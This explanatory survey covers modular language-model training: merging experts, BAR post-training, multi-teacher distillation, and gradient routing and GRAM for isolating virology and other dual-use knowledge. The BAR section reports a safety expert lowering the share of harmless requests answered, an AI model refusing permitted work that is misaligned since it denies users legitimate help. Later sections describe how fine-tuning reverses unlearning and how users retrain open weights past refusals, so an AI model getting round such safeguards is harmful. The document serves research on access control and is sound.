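The result has the same form as a LoRA adapter. The researchers tried ranks from 1 upward for six of FlexOlmo's published experts. In the best combination, the news expert had a rank of 1 and the mathematics expert a rank of 2,048. This model had 10.75 billion parameters and averaged 47.18 across 120 tasks, while the version with full-size experts had 33.27 billion and averaged 45.46. Both ran four experts per token.

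Discarding most of what an expert learned improves the model, probably in part because full-size experts interfere with one another. When Pirchert and colleagues ran all seven full-size experts at once, the average fell to 41.30, whereas the compressed version stayed at 47.11. Shi and colleagues had earlier found that performance levelled off beyond four active experts but did not fall.

The choice of tests probably helped too, since they covered general knowledge and reasoning but not news writing or programming, both of which Ai2 had tested. A rank-1 news expert is almost a copy of the public expert, so it can do well on general questions even if it has lost most of what it learned from the news. Reasoning tasks generally needed higher ranks, and the mathematics expert was the only one of the six that scored worse after compression.

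The study is good evidence that another group could reuse and shrink FlexOlmo's parts. Its training data included no Danish text and no institution's private data, so the study has not yet tested the cooperation that the project was set up for.

### Joining finished models without training

FlexOlmo's contributors have to train their experts from the start to be joined later. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (Fanì and Ersoy, 2026) presents DUME, a method for joining existing specialist models that have the same architecture. Like Branch-Train-MiX, DUME averages the attention layers and keeps the feed-forward networks as experts, but it calculates the router directly instead of training it.

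Suppose each row of a matrix $X$ is a token's vector as it enters an MoE layer. The matching row of $Y$ has a 1 in the column for the text's domain and 0 elsewhere. The router's weights are then

$$W = (X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^{\top}Y$$

This is ridge regression, which finds the weights that best predict the domain from the token, while the constant $\lambda$ keeps the weights from growing too large. The products $X^{\top}X$ and $X^{\top}Y$ are sums over tokens, so the developers can process one domain at a time and add its contribution. In one test, 20 labelled examples gave over 99% of the performance that 820 gave.

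Fanì and Ersoy scored each joined model relative to the specialists, with 100 meaning that it equalled each specialist in its own domain. With four 3-billion-parameter models, DUME scored 96.8 on average, compared with 76.3 for simple averaging and 76.9 for their version of Branch-Train-MiX. With four 9-billion-parameter models, DUME's average rose above 100, to 104.0, only because it scored 130.4 in mathematics, where the specialist had overfitted and performed poorly. It averaged about 95 across the other three domains and scored only 81.6 in one of them, instruction following. Training the router afterwards raised the overall score to 109.8, so the calculated router can be improved at this size.

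### What leaving an expert out guarantees

In FlexOlmo's basic design, an owner's data affects only that owner's expert and row of the router. If the developers delete both, every remaining parameter has the value it would have had if the owner had never taken part, so they don't need an experiment to show that the data no longer affects the model. In the team's own trial, leaving out the news expert made the model worse at news writing and had little effect on unrelated tasks.

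DEMix shows why good test results would not prove that a model has forgotten a source. In its smallest model, removing a source's expert raised perplexity on that source from 18.2 to 28.5 on average, close to the 30.6 of a model that had never trained on it. Although this suggests the model forgot the source, the attention layers had learned from all the text, and Gururangan and colleagues say that removing an expert does not guarantee forgetting.

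| Design | What contributors train apart | What can remain after removal |
|---|---|---|
| DEMix | Only experts added later | Learning in the shared layers from the original sources |
| Branch-Train-Merge | Complete models | Learning in the seed model, and in later models that started from the removed one |
| Branch-Train-MiX | Complete models, before joint fine-tuning | Learning in the shared layers, the router and the other experts |
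| FlexOlmo | One expert and one router row each | Learning in the public model, and effects of the optional router training |
| DUME | Complete models | Nothing, if the developers recalculate the shared layers and router |

In both Branch-Train-Merge and FlexOlmo, removing an expert fully removes its owner's data only if the starting model never saw that data. Articles that a publisher has since put behind a paywall may already be in the public text used to train the starting model, and removing the publisher's expert would not remove them. FlexOlmo's optional router training also weakens this guarantee, because an owner's private documents determine which public documents stand in for them, and training on those substitutes adjusts every row of the router. To remove that influence, the developers would have to repeat the router training without the owner's substitutes.

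DUME can remove a model from its average exactly. If three models have the values 2, 4 and 9 for some parameter, the average is 5, and removing the third gives $(3 \times 5 - 9)/2 = 3$, the average of the other two. Updating the router takes more work, because the token vectors used to calculate it passed through attention layers that included the removed model. To remove every trace of that model, the developers have to recompute the vectors for the remaining domains.

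Even if withdrawing an expert is guaranteed to remove everything the model learned from the owner's data, the model may have learned the same facts or skills elsewhere. FlexOlmo's public model scored 76.0 on news writing before anyone added a news expert, and the complete model scored 80.7, so the model can still write news after a newspaper withdraws its expert.

Withdrawal also depends on whoever runs the model. Ai2 has published six of the seven experts it trained on the simulated private datasets, and leaving one out of a hosted model does not affect copies that others have already downloaded.

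## Can one part be added or replaced without harming the others?

FlexOlmo's contributors add knowledge during pretraining. Developers also want to change finished models, for example to improve their coding or make them better at refusing harmful requests. When all skills share one network, training one can damage the others, so developers often retrain on everything.

Separate experts avoid much of that damage. Using the BAR method, researchers replaced a model's coding expert and left its average scores in other domains almost unchanged. They also trained a separate expert for safety. But some abilities declined as they added experts, and nearly all the experts had to run on every token. DeepSeek and several other developers also train specialists separately, then teach a single network to imitate them all. That network takes less compute to run, but it can't be separated into specialists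 again.

### Why new training damages old abilities

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. Suppose a network has a single weight $w$, its loss on an old task is $(w - 1)^2$, and its loss on a new task is $(w - 3)^2$. After training on the old task, $w = 1$. Training on the new task alone then moves $w$ to 3 and raises the old loss from 0 to 4, because the gradient of the new loss contains no information about the old task. Training on both tasks at once brings $w$ to 2, where each loss is 1. With the billions of weights in a real network, training can often find values that suit both tasks much better than this, but only if the training data represents both.

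The damage can be large. In Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a model's score for following instructions fell from 85% to 45% after further training on new documents alone. When the lab mixed in general data, the score fell only to 79%. *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation* (2026) lists such mixing as a common remedy, along with replay, which means training again on examples from earlier tasks.

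Both remedies require the old data or a good substitute for it, and the amount to process grows with every domain. If ten domains of equal size arrive one at a time, a developer who retrains on everything after each arrival processes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 domains' worth of data, while one who trains only the new part processes ten. For $n$ domains, the totals are $n(n+1)/2$ and $n$. Retraining may also require the original pretrained checkpoint and a new search for the right data mixture. People who download an open-weight model often have neither the checkpoint nor the data.

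### A new part for every task

Freezing the weights that an old task uses keeps later training from harming it. Gesmundo and Dean (2022), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Dynamic Introduction of Tasks in Large-scale Multitask Learning*, built an image-recognition system that works this way. To add a task, the system picks one of its existing models as a parent and copies some of its layers. It trains only the copies and a new output layer. The child model shares the parent's other layers, which stay frozen. The system tries many children, which differ in the layers copied and the training settings, and keeps the best one.

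The finished system handled 69 image-classification tasks and used about 2.3% of its parameters for any one of them. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it made 15% fewer errors than the best earlier model trained on public data. Gesmundo and Dean could also mark a task as private, so that no other task could use or copy the layers trained on its data. In a small demonstration with handwritten numerals, the private Telugu task built on layers from the public Bangla and Devanagari tasks, but those tasks could not build on the Telugu layers. Deleting the Telugu layers would remove what the system had learned from the private data. A follow-up, *A Continual Development Methodology for Large-scale Multitask Dynamic ML Systems* (2022), added more tasks to the 69-task system.

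The design works because every image comes with a task label that specifies which layers to run. A single request to a language model can involve several tasks. For example, someone might ask for a program that solves an equation and then uses an online tool to send the answer, and the request might also be harmful. Several parts then have to work on the same text, and the system needs a way to set how much each contributes.

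### BAR: a separate training pipeline for each expert

BAR, short for Branch-Adapt-Route, adapts FlexOlmo's approach to post-training. Jacob Morrison, Sanjay Adhikesaven and colleagues, most of them at Ai2, published it in April 2026 in *Train Separately, Merge Together*. They started with a dense model of 7 billion parameters, based on Ai2's Olmo 2, that had already finished post-training as a general assistant. They then added experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety:

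1. For each domain, they built an MoE model with two experts per layer. One was the anchor expert, a frozen copy of the finished model's feed-forward network. The other started from the pretrained version of that network, before post-training had shaped its behaviour.
2. They trained the second expert through the stages its domain needed. Mathematics and code went through mid-training on up to 50 billion tokens, supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check. Tool use and safety had only supervised fine-tuning.
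3. They unfroze the shared layers gradually. During mid-training all of them stayed frozen. During fine-tuning, the layers that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into output probabilities could change. During reinforcement learning, attention could change as well.
4. They put the four domain experts beside one anchor and averaged the shared layers that had come to differ.
5. They froze everything except the router and trained it on 5% of the fine-tuning data, sampled from all the domains.

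The third step is the main difference from FlexOlmo, which keeps the shared layers frozen throughout. The tool-use expert scored 20.3 on a test of calling software functions when it was fine-tuned with those layers frozen. It scored 46.4 with the input and output layers unfrozen, because it could then learn the special tokens that mark a function call. Reinforcement learning failed entirely with the shared layers frozen, and the reward curve was flat, according to Ai2's announcement. The researchers suggest that pretraining mostly adds knowledge, which feed-forward networks can hold, while post-training changes behaviour and so requires changes to attention too.

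Unfreezing weakens FlexOlmo's guarantee about removing an expert, because in BAR each domain also affects the averaged layers and the router. A developer who has kept the separately trained models can recompute the average without one of them and retrain the router, but someone with only the combined model can't.

A frozen anchor also does not prevent forgetting by itself. After fine-tuning on mathematics data alone, the two-expert model's chat score fell from 48.9 to 15.7, even though the model still had an intact copy of the original feed-forward network alongside the new expert. Mixing in the general data used for the original model brought the score up to 40.9. BAR therefore still relies on mixing data, as earlier methods did, but does this for one expert at a time.

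The researchers compared BAR with six alternatives on 19 tests. The overall score is the average of the five categories shown here and two others, knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 48.9 |
| BAR | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 | 38.7 |
| Retraining on all domains, with mid-training | 50.5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 | 43.2 |
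| Retraining on all domains, without mid-training | 47.8 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 | 43.9 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 46.7 | 62.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 93.9 | 36.4 |
| Training on one domain after another | 45.3 | 45.0 | 42.9 | 40.9 | 93.1 | 38.8 |
| Weight averaging, without mid-training | 36.9 | 32.9 | 25.1 | 19.7 | 78.5 | 42.6 |
| Weight averaging, with mid-training | 6.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 19.7 | 9.1 | 5.9 |

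BAR scored 1.3 points higher than retraining without mid-training, but this is weak evidence for modularity because BAR's mathematics and code experts did have mid-training. Retraining with mid-training is the fairer comparison, and it scored 1.4 points higher than BAR, mostly because of code. So training the domains separately gave slightly worse results than training them together with the same stages.

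Averaging whole models after mid-training nearly destroyed their performance, probably because mid-training had moved their weights too far apart. BAR also averages weights, but only in the shared layers, which stayed frozen during mid-training and so had less chance to diverge.

### What happens to the other domains

BAR succeeds most clearly at replacing experts. The researchers first built the model with a code expert trained on older data, then replaced it with one trained on newer data with reinforcement learning. They retrained the router and left the other experts unchanged. The code score rose from 33.4 to 49.9, chat rose by 1.9 points, and no other category moved by more than 0.5. They also replaced a mathematics expert trained only with supervised learning with one that also had reinforcement learning. The mathematics score rose by 13 points, and the other categories changed by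 between −0.5 and +1.1.

Adding experts had more side effects. The table follows the model as it grew.

| Score | Original | + mathematics | + code | + tool use | + safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 7.0 | 40.0 | 37.3 | 32.4 | 31.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 40.2 | 75.8 | 79.8 | 80.6 | 80.8 |
| Code, average | 11.8 | 20.2 | 48.1 | 48.3 | 49.9 |
| Chat, average | 48.9 | 43.4 | 38.5 | 40.6 | 38.7 |
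| Safety, average | 51.3 | 69.5 | 72.4 | 74.9 | 94.0 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100.0 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 88.0 |

Morrison and colleagues conclude that the experts do not interfere with one another, and the category averages mostly support this. The average mathematics score fell only slightly, from 57.9 with one domain expert to 56.2 with four. But scores rose by 5 points on school problems and fell by 8.4 on competition problems, a loss of about a quarter of the 33 points that the mathematics expert had added.

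The averaging step may be one cause. With only the mathematics expert, the shared layers keep all the changes from its reinforcement learning, but averaging across four domain experts keeps only a quarter of each one's changes. Nobody has tested this explanation, and poorer routing could have the same effect.

With BAR, chat scores fell by about 10 points, and nearly all of that drop had occurred by the time the model had its second domain expert. Retraining lowered them by only 5 to 6 points. A developer who cares most about general conversation would therefore lose more of the original model's ability with BAR than with retraining.

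### Safety as an expert of its own

Safety training usually affects the whole network. In BAR, the researchers instead trained one expert for safety, using examples of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, mixed with general data. The combined model's safety score rose from 74.9 to 94.0 after they added this expert, while its mathematics and tool use scores changed by less than half a point and its code score rose by 1.6.

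The safety score averages five tests. Four mainly measure whether the model refuses harmful requests, and all four improved by 21 to 33 points. On HarmBench, for example, the score rose from 62.8 to 90.0. The fifth test consists of harmless requests, and the share the model answered fell from 98.8% to 88.0%. The model retrained without mid-training still answered 98.8% of them, though it was weaker on three of the other four tests. BAR's higher safety average therefore reflects a model that is more cautious as well as better.

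Training for other skills also changed safety. Fine-tuning on mathematics data alone lowered the safety score from 51.3 to 43.2, although nothing in such data encourages harmful answers. With general data mixed in, the mathematics expert scored 72.7, above the original model, perhaps because the general data contains refusals. Mathematics was the only domain where safety fell; fine-tuning on code alone raised the score to 65.4, and tool-use data alone raised it to 73.2. But tool-use training also lowered the score for answering harmless requests from 100 to 62.8, so part of the safety gain may have come from the model becoming less willing or able to answer any request. Developers evidently can't assume that harmless training data will leave refusals unchanged, or predict from the subject whether they will increase or decrease.

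The researchers argue that modular training protects safety in another way. In an ordinary pipeline, reinforcement learning on mathematics and code comes last, after the model has learned to refuse, and can weaken that training. Their evidence is mixed. BAR scored higher on safety than both retrained models, but the model trained on one domain after another scored 93.1, less than a point below BAR, even though it should be especially prone to forgetting. During the experts' own reinforcement learning, safety fell by 2 points in the code expert and rose by 2.7 in the mathematics expert.

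There is better evidence that later upgrades to other experts preserve the safety expert's effect. The safety score was 94.3 with the old code expert and 94.0 with the new one, and it rose from 92.9 to 94.0 when the researchers upgraded the mathematics expert. A company could apparently improve its coding expert without repeating its safety training, though it would still have to repeat its safety tests. The five tests used here consist mainly of written requests, so they give little indication of whether the model would refuse to do something harmful with the tools that another expert had taught it to use.

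### Why nearly all the experts have to run

An MoE model normally saves computation by running only a few experts per token. BAR mostly loses that advantage, as the researchers found when they trained and ran it with fewer active experts.

| Active experts | Overall | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.1 | 12.2 | 10.3 | 86.5 |
| 2 | 38.8 | 23.4 | 19.3 | 91.9 |
| 3 | 36.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 93.3 |
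| 4 | 48.2 | 55.1 | 48.5 | 94.5 |
| 5 | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 94.0 |

With four active experts, the model does almost as well as with five, but with three it loses most of its ability in mathematics and code. Routing is probably the cause. Before merging, the mathematics expert and the anchor together scored 55.8 in mathematics, so two experts are enough if they are the right ones. The combined model scored only 23.4 with two active experts, which suggests that the router often picked the wrong pair.

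Safety held up far better. With one expert active, the model scored 86.5 on safety, up from 74.9 before the safety expert was added, while its overall score was slightly below the original model's. Refusing may be easier than mathematics, since it can take only a sentence and doesn't require a long chain of correct steps. The researchers did not remove the safety expert and test the other four, so the result doesn't show that refusal is confined to that expert.

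If BAR's experts are the same size as FlexOlmo's, the five-expert model has about 24 billion parameters and uses nearly all of them on every token. The retrained model with mid-training had 7 billion and scored slightly higher. BAR would therefore take less compute to update than the retrained model, but perhaps three times as much to run. That may suit a research group that often changes its model and has few users, but not a company that serves millions of people. The researchers propose splitting each expert into smaller ones so the router can choose more finely, but they have not tried it.

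The anchor also limits upgrades, because every domain expert learns to work beside one particular frozen network. BAR lets developers improve one specialty with little compute, but if they want a better general model underneath, they have to retrain all the domain experts. In practice, the general model changes with each new generation. The evidence is also limited to one 7-billion-parameter starting model and four domains, far fewer domains than a commercial model has to cover.

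### Distilling specialists into one network

DeepSeek trains separate specialists for its V4 models but does not keep them as separate parts of the final model. It trains specialists for each domain, with different ones for quick answers and for long reasoning. It then transfers their skills to a single model by on-policy distillation, which replaced an earlier stage of reinforcement learning on all the domains together. *DeepSeek-V4* describes using more than ten specialists as teachers for that model.

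In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities for the next token. "On-policy" means that the student writes the text it learns from. The student answers a mathematics problem, for instance, and the mathematics specialist reads the answer and computes what probabilities it would have given at each position. Training then moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. For student $\pi_\theta$ and teachers $\pi_{E_1}, \dots, \pi_{E_N}$ with weights $w_i$, DeepSeek minimises

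$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_E) = \sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v) \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_E(v)}$$

where the second formula applies at each position and $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary. If only two tokens are possible and the student gives each a probability of 0.5 while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.51.

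This method gives the student feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning often gives one reward for a whole answer. It also corrects the student in situations that its own mistakes lead to, which a student that only copies the teacher's finished answers never sees in training. To save computation, earlier systems often compared the student's and teacher's probabilities only for the token the student had written. DeepSeek compares them across the full vocabulary, which it found more stable.

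The approach spread quickly. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists Kimi K3, GLM-5, MiMo-V2-Flash and Nemotron-Cascade 2 as models trained this way. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve specialists in a model with 250 billion parameters. Each prompt goes to only one teacher, so extra teachers do not add to the computation for a batch. They also do not make the finished model larger, so a student that has learned from twelve specialists takes no more computation to run than one that has learned from two.

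Distillation can transfer most of what the specialists know. *MOPD* (2026) tested it on Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the student closed 91 to 95% of the gap to its teachers in every domain. It also outperformed models produced by joint reinforcement learning, by reinforcement learning on one domain after another, and by weight merging. Training was stable only when the teachers came from the same original model as the student. Merging separately trained models similarly requires a common starting point.

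*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, compares the student model with its teachers on twelve tests. The student matched or beat the best teacher on eight. On a test of finding information online, it scored 45.4 against the teacher's 51.7, and its creative writing score fell from 90.1 before distillation to 86.2 after. One of Xiaomi's teachers specialised in safety, but none of the twelve tests measures safety, so the comparison cannot show how much of that teacher's behaviour the student kept.

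A domain with short answers can have too little influence on what the student learns. In an academic test, *Open-MOPD*, Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) trained three specialists from a model with 3 billion parameters, for mathematics, code and following instructions. A plain version of the method recovered only 35.6% of the specialists' combined improvement, mainly because the instruction-following answers were so short. Instruction-following prompts made up 20.3% of the total, but their answers supplied only 0.99% of the tokens the student learned from. Recovery rose to 83.4% after the researchers balanced the domains by tokens, gave more weight to those that lagged behind and kept the student's probabilities up to date. One form of weight merging, which needs no further training, recovered 71.7%. Refusals also tend to be short, so a safety teacher could have the same problem, although this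 study did not include one.

A model can also score well in the trained domains while getting worse elsewhere. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, distilled several teachers into Qwen3-8B. The students reached 96 to 103% of their teachers' scores on mathematics like that in the training data, but on harder problems they did 2 to 16% worse than the model they had started from. The teachers, which were specialists trained by reinforcement learning, had lost more ability than the students, so distillation reduced the damage but did not undo it. A stronger teacher alone did not solve the problem, but replacing 10% of the training data with more varied problems did. DeepSeek's losses may well be smaller, because its models are far larger and its data is presumably much broader.

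The same study tested tasks that combine skills. One student learned to code from one teacher and to handle long documents from another, and improved at both. But on coding tasks that involved long documents, it scored 44, the same as before distillation, while its teachers scored 50 and 58. BAR's tests measure each domain separately, so it is unknown whether experts that remain separate would combine their skills better.

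Researchers disagree about whether training a model on its own outputs protects it from forgetting. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method as a way to learn from demonstrations while keeping old skills. At Thinking Machines Lab, on-policy distillation restored the instruction-following score from 79% to 83%, close to the original 85%. But *Denser ≠ Better* found that a related method sped up learning in the new domain without preventing forgetting, and that it could collapse on unfamiliar tasks.

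Distillation spreads what the student learns from each teacher through the same weights. DeepSeek can still improve its coding specialist on its own, but the improvement reaches users only after another round of distillation, which has to include the other domains or the student may forget them. If one specialist learned from data that its owner later withdraws, deleting the specialist doesn't change the finished model. DeepSeek would have to repeat the distillation without that specialist, starting from a checkpoint that had never learned from it.

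## Can a dangerous capability be kept in a part that can be removed?

For a subject such as virology, a developer may want to keep the knowledge in one module, so that deleting the module removes it. Researchers have come close to this in models of up to 5 billion parameters. Deleting the module leaves a model about as poor at virology text as one trained without the virology papers, and brief fine-tuning restores little of what it lost. A newer method does something similar for MoE models that have finished pretraining. Nobody has tried either method on models as large as the leading commercial ones, and the general biology knowledge left in the model may be enough for some dangerous tasks.

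### One body of knowledge, different users

Knowledge of virology can help a researcher make a vaccine or help an attacker make a pathogen deadlier. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary of research by the company and its partners, gives the example of a vetted biosecurity laboratory that would get a version of the model with advanced virology knowledge. Everyone else would get a version without it, and the two would otherwise be equally capable. Each version's capability profile is the set of capabilities it is meant to have.

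A developer could create each profile by leaving the sensitive text out of the training data (data filtering). An attacker can't recover that text from a filtered model, because the model never learned it. But every profile needs its own training run, and even one run of a leading model is very expensive. Four sensitive subjects, each either included or left out, give 2⁴ = 16 profiles and so require 16 runs.

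Companies instead train one model to refuse harmful requests and use classifiers to screen its inputs and outputs. Both measures leave the knowledge in the weights, where a user who gets past them can still reach it. If the weights are public, anyone can run the model without the classifiers and retrain it to stop refusing.

Unlearning is an attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. One method, gradient ascent, changes the weights to raise the loss on text containing that knowledge. Another, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), pushes the model's internal vectors for that text toward a random direction and is meant to leave its vectors for other text unchanged.

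Unlearning is often easy to reverse. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used RMU to remove biology from a small model, and 50 steps of fine-tuning on a mix containing biology text returned its loss on biology to the original level. A model that had never trained on the biology articles needed 325 steps to reach that level, so the unlearned model had evidently kept most of what it knew. Even ordinary fine-tuning can reverse most of the effect. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) used RMU on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an MoE model, and its accuracy on a set of hazardous biology questions fell from 83.2% to 44.1%. Standard fine-tuning on 250 million tokens raised it again to 78.3%.

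### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed deciding in advance where a model stores a subject. Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, and a backward pass, which computes the gradients. Gradient routing leaves the forward pass alone and blocks or weakens some of the gradients, depending on the text. If $a$ is a neuron's output and $m$ is a mask between 0 and 1, the network uses

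$$a' = m\,a + (1 - m)\,\text{stop}(a)$$

where "stop" returns the same number but lets no gradient through. The value of $a'$ always equals $a$, so the prediction doesn't change. When $m = 0$, however, the weights that produced $a$ learn nothing through that neuron.

The researchers first tried to remove stories about forests from a model with 28 million parameters. They used gradient routing to direct learning from those stories into extra neurons, deleted the neurons after training, and repaired the damage with a little fine-tuning. When every forest story had a label, filtering the stories out of the training data made them hardest for the model to relearn. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, but it also made the model worse on other stories.

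Cloud and colleagues attribute this advantage to an effect they call absorption. Training on labelled examples produces neurons that are useful for a subject, and those neurons then help to predict unlabelled text on the same subject. This reduces the prediction error, so the rest of the network has less to learn from that text. In another model, they routed only the word "California" to one position in the internal vectors. After training, the words most closely aligned with that position also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed there.

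In their virology test, they routed 20 words, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a 700-million-parameter model. Deleting those neurons raised the loss on ordinary web text even more than on hazardous biology text, by 1.94 nats compared with 1.69. They then repaired the model with web text and retrained it briefly on two biology documents. After that, the effect of the removal was selective but small, with the loss 0.18 nats above its original level on biology text and 0.03 above it on web text. This means the model gave correct biology tokens about 17% less probability than before, and correct web tokens about 3% less.

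Shilov and colleagues changed the method to do less harm. They block the gradients of the weights themselves, whereas the earlier version blocked gradients on their way through the network and so distorted what other weights learned. Their rule depends on the label:

| Text | Parts that make the prediction | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | The whole model | The removable part |
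| Labelled as another subject | The model without the removable part | The permanent part |
| Unlabelled | The whole model | The whole model |

The model had 254 million parameters and was trained on English Wikipedia. The removable part consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer. At the same loss on general subjects, the model without this part was worse at biology than a model trained without biology articles, even when a strict filter also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Relearning biology took 350 steps, as many as after strict filtering and seven times as many as after RMU. The method needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance.

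The team also measured leakage, the share of unlabelled text whose content ends up in the permanent part. In a test with English and Spanish stories, a model trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish kept about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but all of these models are tiny by current standards.

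### GRAM: a module for each subject

Removing one part gives a developer two versions of a model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to many versions with GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Most of the team worked at AE Studio, in collaboration with Anthropic. In every layer, GRAM adds several small modules beside the usual feed-forward network, which the researchers call the core. If $h$ is a token's vector, the layer computes

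$$y = E_{\text{core}}(h) + \sum_i m_i\,E_i(h)$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. GRAM has no learned router, so it is not an MoE model. The label on the text sets the switches during training, and whoever runs the model sets them afterwards. It works as follows:

1. The developers sort the training text into a general set and one set for each sensitive subject.
2. On general text, the core makes the prediction and learns from it. With probability $p_{\text{cr}}$, a randomly chosen module also takes part and learns, so that the core gets used to working with modules on or off.
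3. On virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from it, but the core and the other shared layers learn only with probability $p_{\text{as}}$.
4. After training, the operator keeps the modules that belong to the chosen capability profile and switches off or deletes the others.

The second probability, $p_{\text{as}}$, controls the tradeoff between isolation and performance by setting how often the virology text changes the shared weights. This ranges from never at 0 to always at 1, where the core learns virology along with the module.

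### The compute ratio

To compare subjects and model sizes, Roland and colleagues convert losses into amounts of training. They first train an ordinary model, the baseline, on all the data and record its loss on each subject about 100 times along the way. They fit a curve to these points, where $s$ is the number of training steps, and use it to look up when the baseline reached any given loss $\ell$:

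$$L(s) = A\,(s + s_0)^{-\alpha}, \qquad \text{compute ratio} = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{model}})}{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{baseline}})}$$

A compute ratio of 0.60 on virology means that the model has the same loss on virology text as the baseline had after 60% of its training. A ratio of 1 means that the model matches the finished baseline, and a higher ratio means that it predicts the text better.

Loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later, so the last 40% may change it only a little. A ratio of 0.60 therefore does not mean that the model has lost 40% of its knowledge. If $\alpha$ were 0.1 and $s_0$ negligible, for example, that ratio would correspond to a loss just 5% higher than the baseline's.

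The first test used children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had removable modules. The models had about 26 million parameters. In the table, "branched" models start from a model trained on general stories and then learn a topic separately. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to give every token equal probability on unwanted text.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
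|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Branched, with LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Branched, complete models | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Unlearning with MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The filtered models still scored 0.78 on topics they had never trained on, because they learned most of the same language from stories about other topics. Matching the filtered models is therefore a more realistic target for removal than a ratio of 0. GRAM closely matched them in every column, while fine-tuning undid almost all of the unlearning. DEMix, which has no large always-on core, scored only 0.25 on general stories.

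In the same data, raising $p_{\text{as}}$ from 0 to 1 improved the score on the topics kept from 0.88 to 1.04, but it also raised the score on the topics removed from 0.69 to 0.89. With $p_{\text{cr}}$ at 0, the model scored 0.98 on general stories with every module off and 0.87 with one on. Middle values of $p_{\text{cr}}$ brought both scores to about 0.93. With $p_{\text{cr}}$ at 1, the core relied on having a module on, and its score with all of them off fell to 0.79.

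### Tests on dual-use subjects

The main test used models with 800 million parameters. The general data was 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. There were also about 40 million tokens on each of four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code, which stood in for a company's private software. The general data included scientific papers in the same format as the sensitive ones, so that a model couldn't seem better at virology just by learning how papers are laid out. $p_{\text{as}}$ was 0.5, so half of the sensitive batches also trained the core.

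GRAM scored close to filtering on general text, on the subjects it kept and on those it removed. Filtering needed five training runs to produce the five profiles compared, while GRAM needed one, with the same computation as the baseline. Switching on one module added 10% to the width of each feed-forward network. The way the team's software combined gradients lowered GRAM's performance on the subjects it kept. To offset this, the team sampled the sensitive text three or four times as often for GRAM, and they think its scores at this size still slightly underestimate its performance.

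To imitate an attacker, the researchers fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from each removed subject, for up to 200 passes, and kept the best result. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, while the model unlearned with MaxEnt recovered most of its ability. The simulated attacker had little data, just over 1% of what the baseline had learned from. Roland and colleagues expect that someone with much more data or computing power would partly restore the ability even in filtered models.

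They then trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with more text for the larger ones, and tested the profile that keeps only virology. GRAM performed similarly to filtering at every size. As the models grew, the ratio on removed subjects fell and fine-tuning restored less of it. The second trend is partly due to the test, because the attacker's data stayed at half a million tokens while the sensitive data grew. The researchers also note that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. The ratio falls because the baseline improves more, so the trend doesn't show that a large model with its modules removed is less dangerous than a small one.

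The two largest sizes had only one run each. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM also did unexpectedly well on the virology it kept. The team had fixed the gradient problem for that run but still sampled the sensitive text more often, and thinks the extra sampling probably caused the result.

### When half the labels are missing

Filtering depends on good labels, which are scarce. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the relevant text, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Using it would have removed over 8% of the training data.

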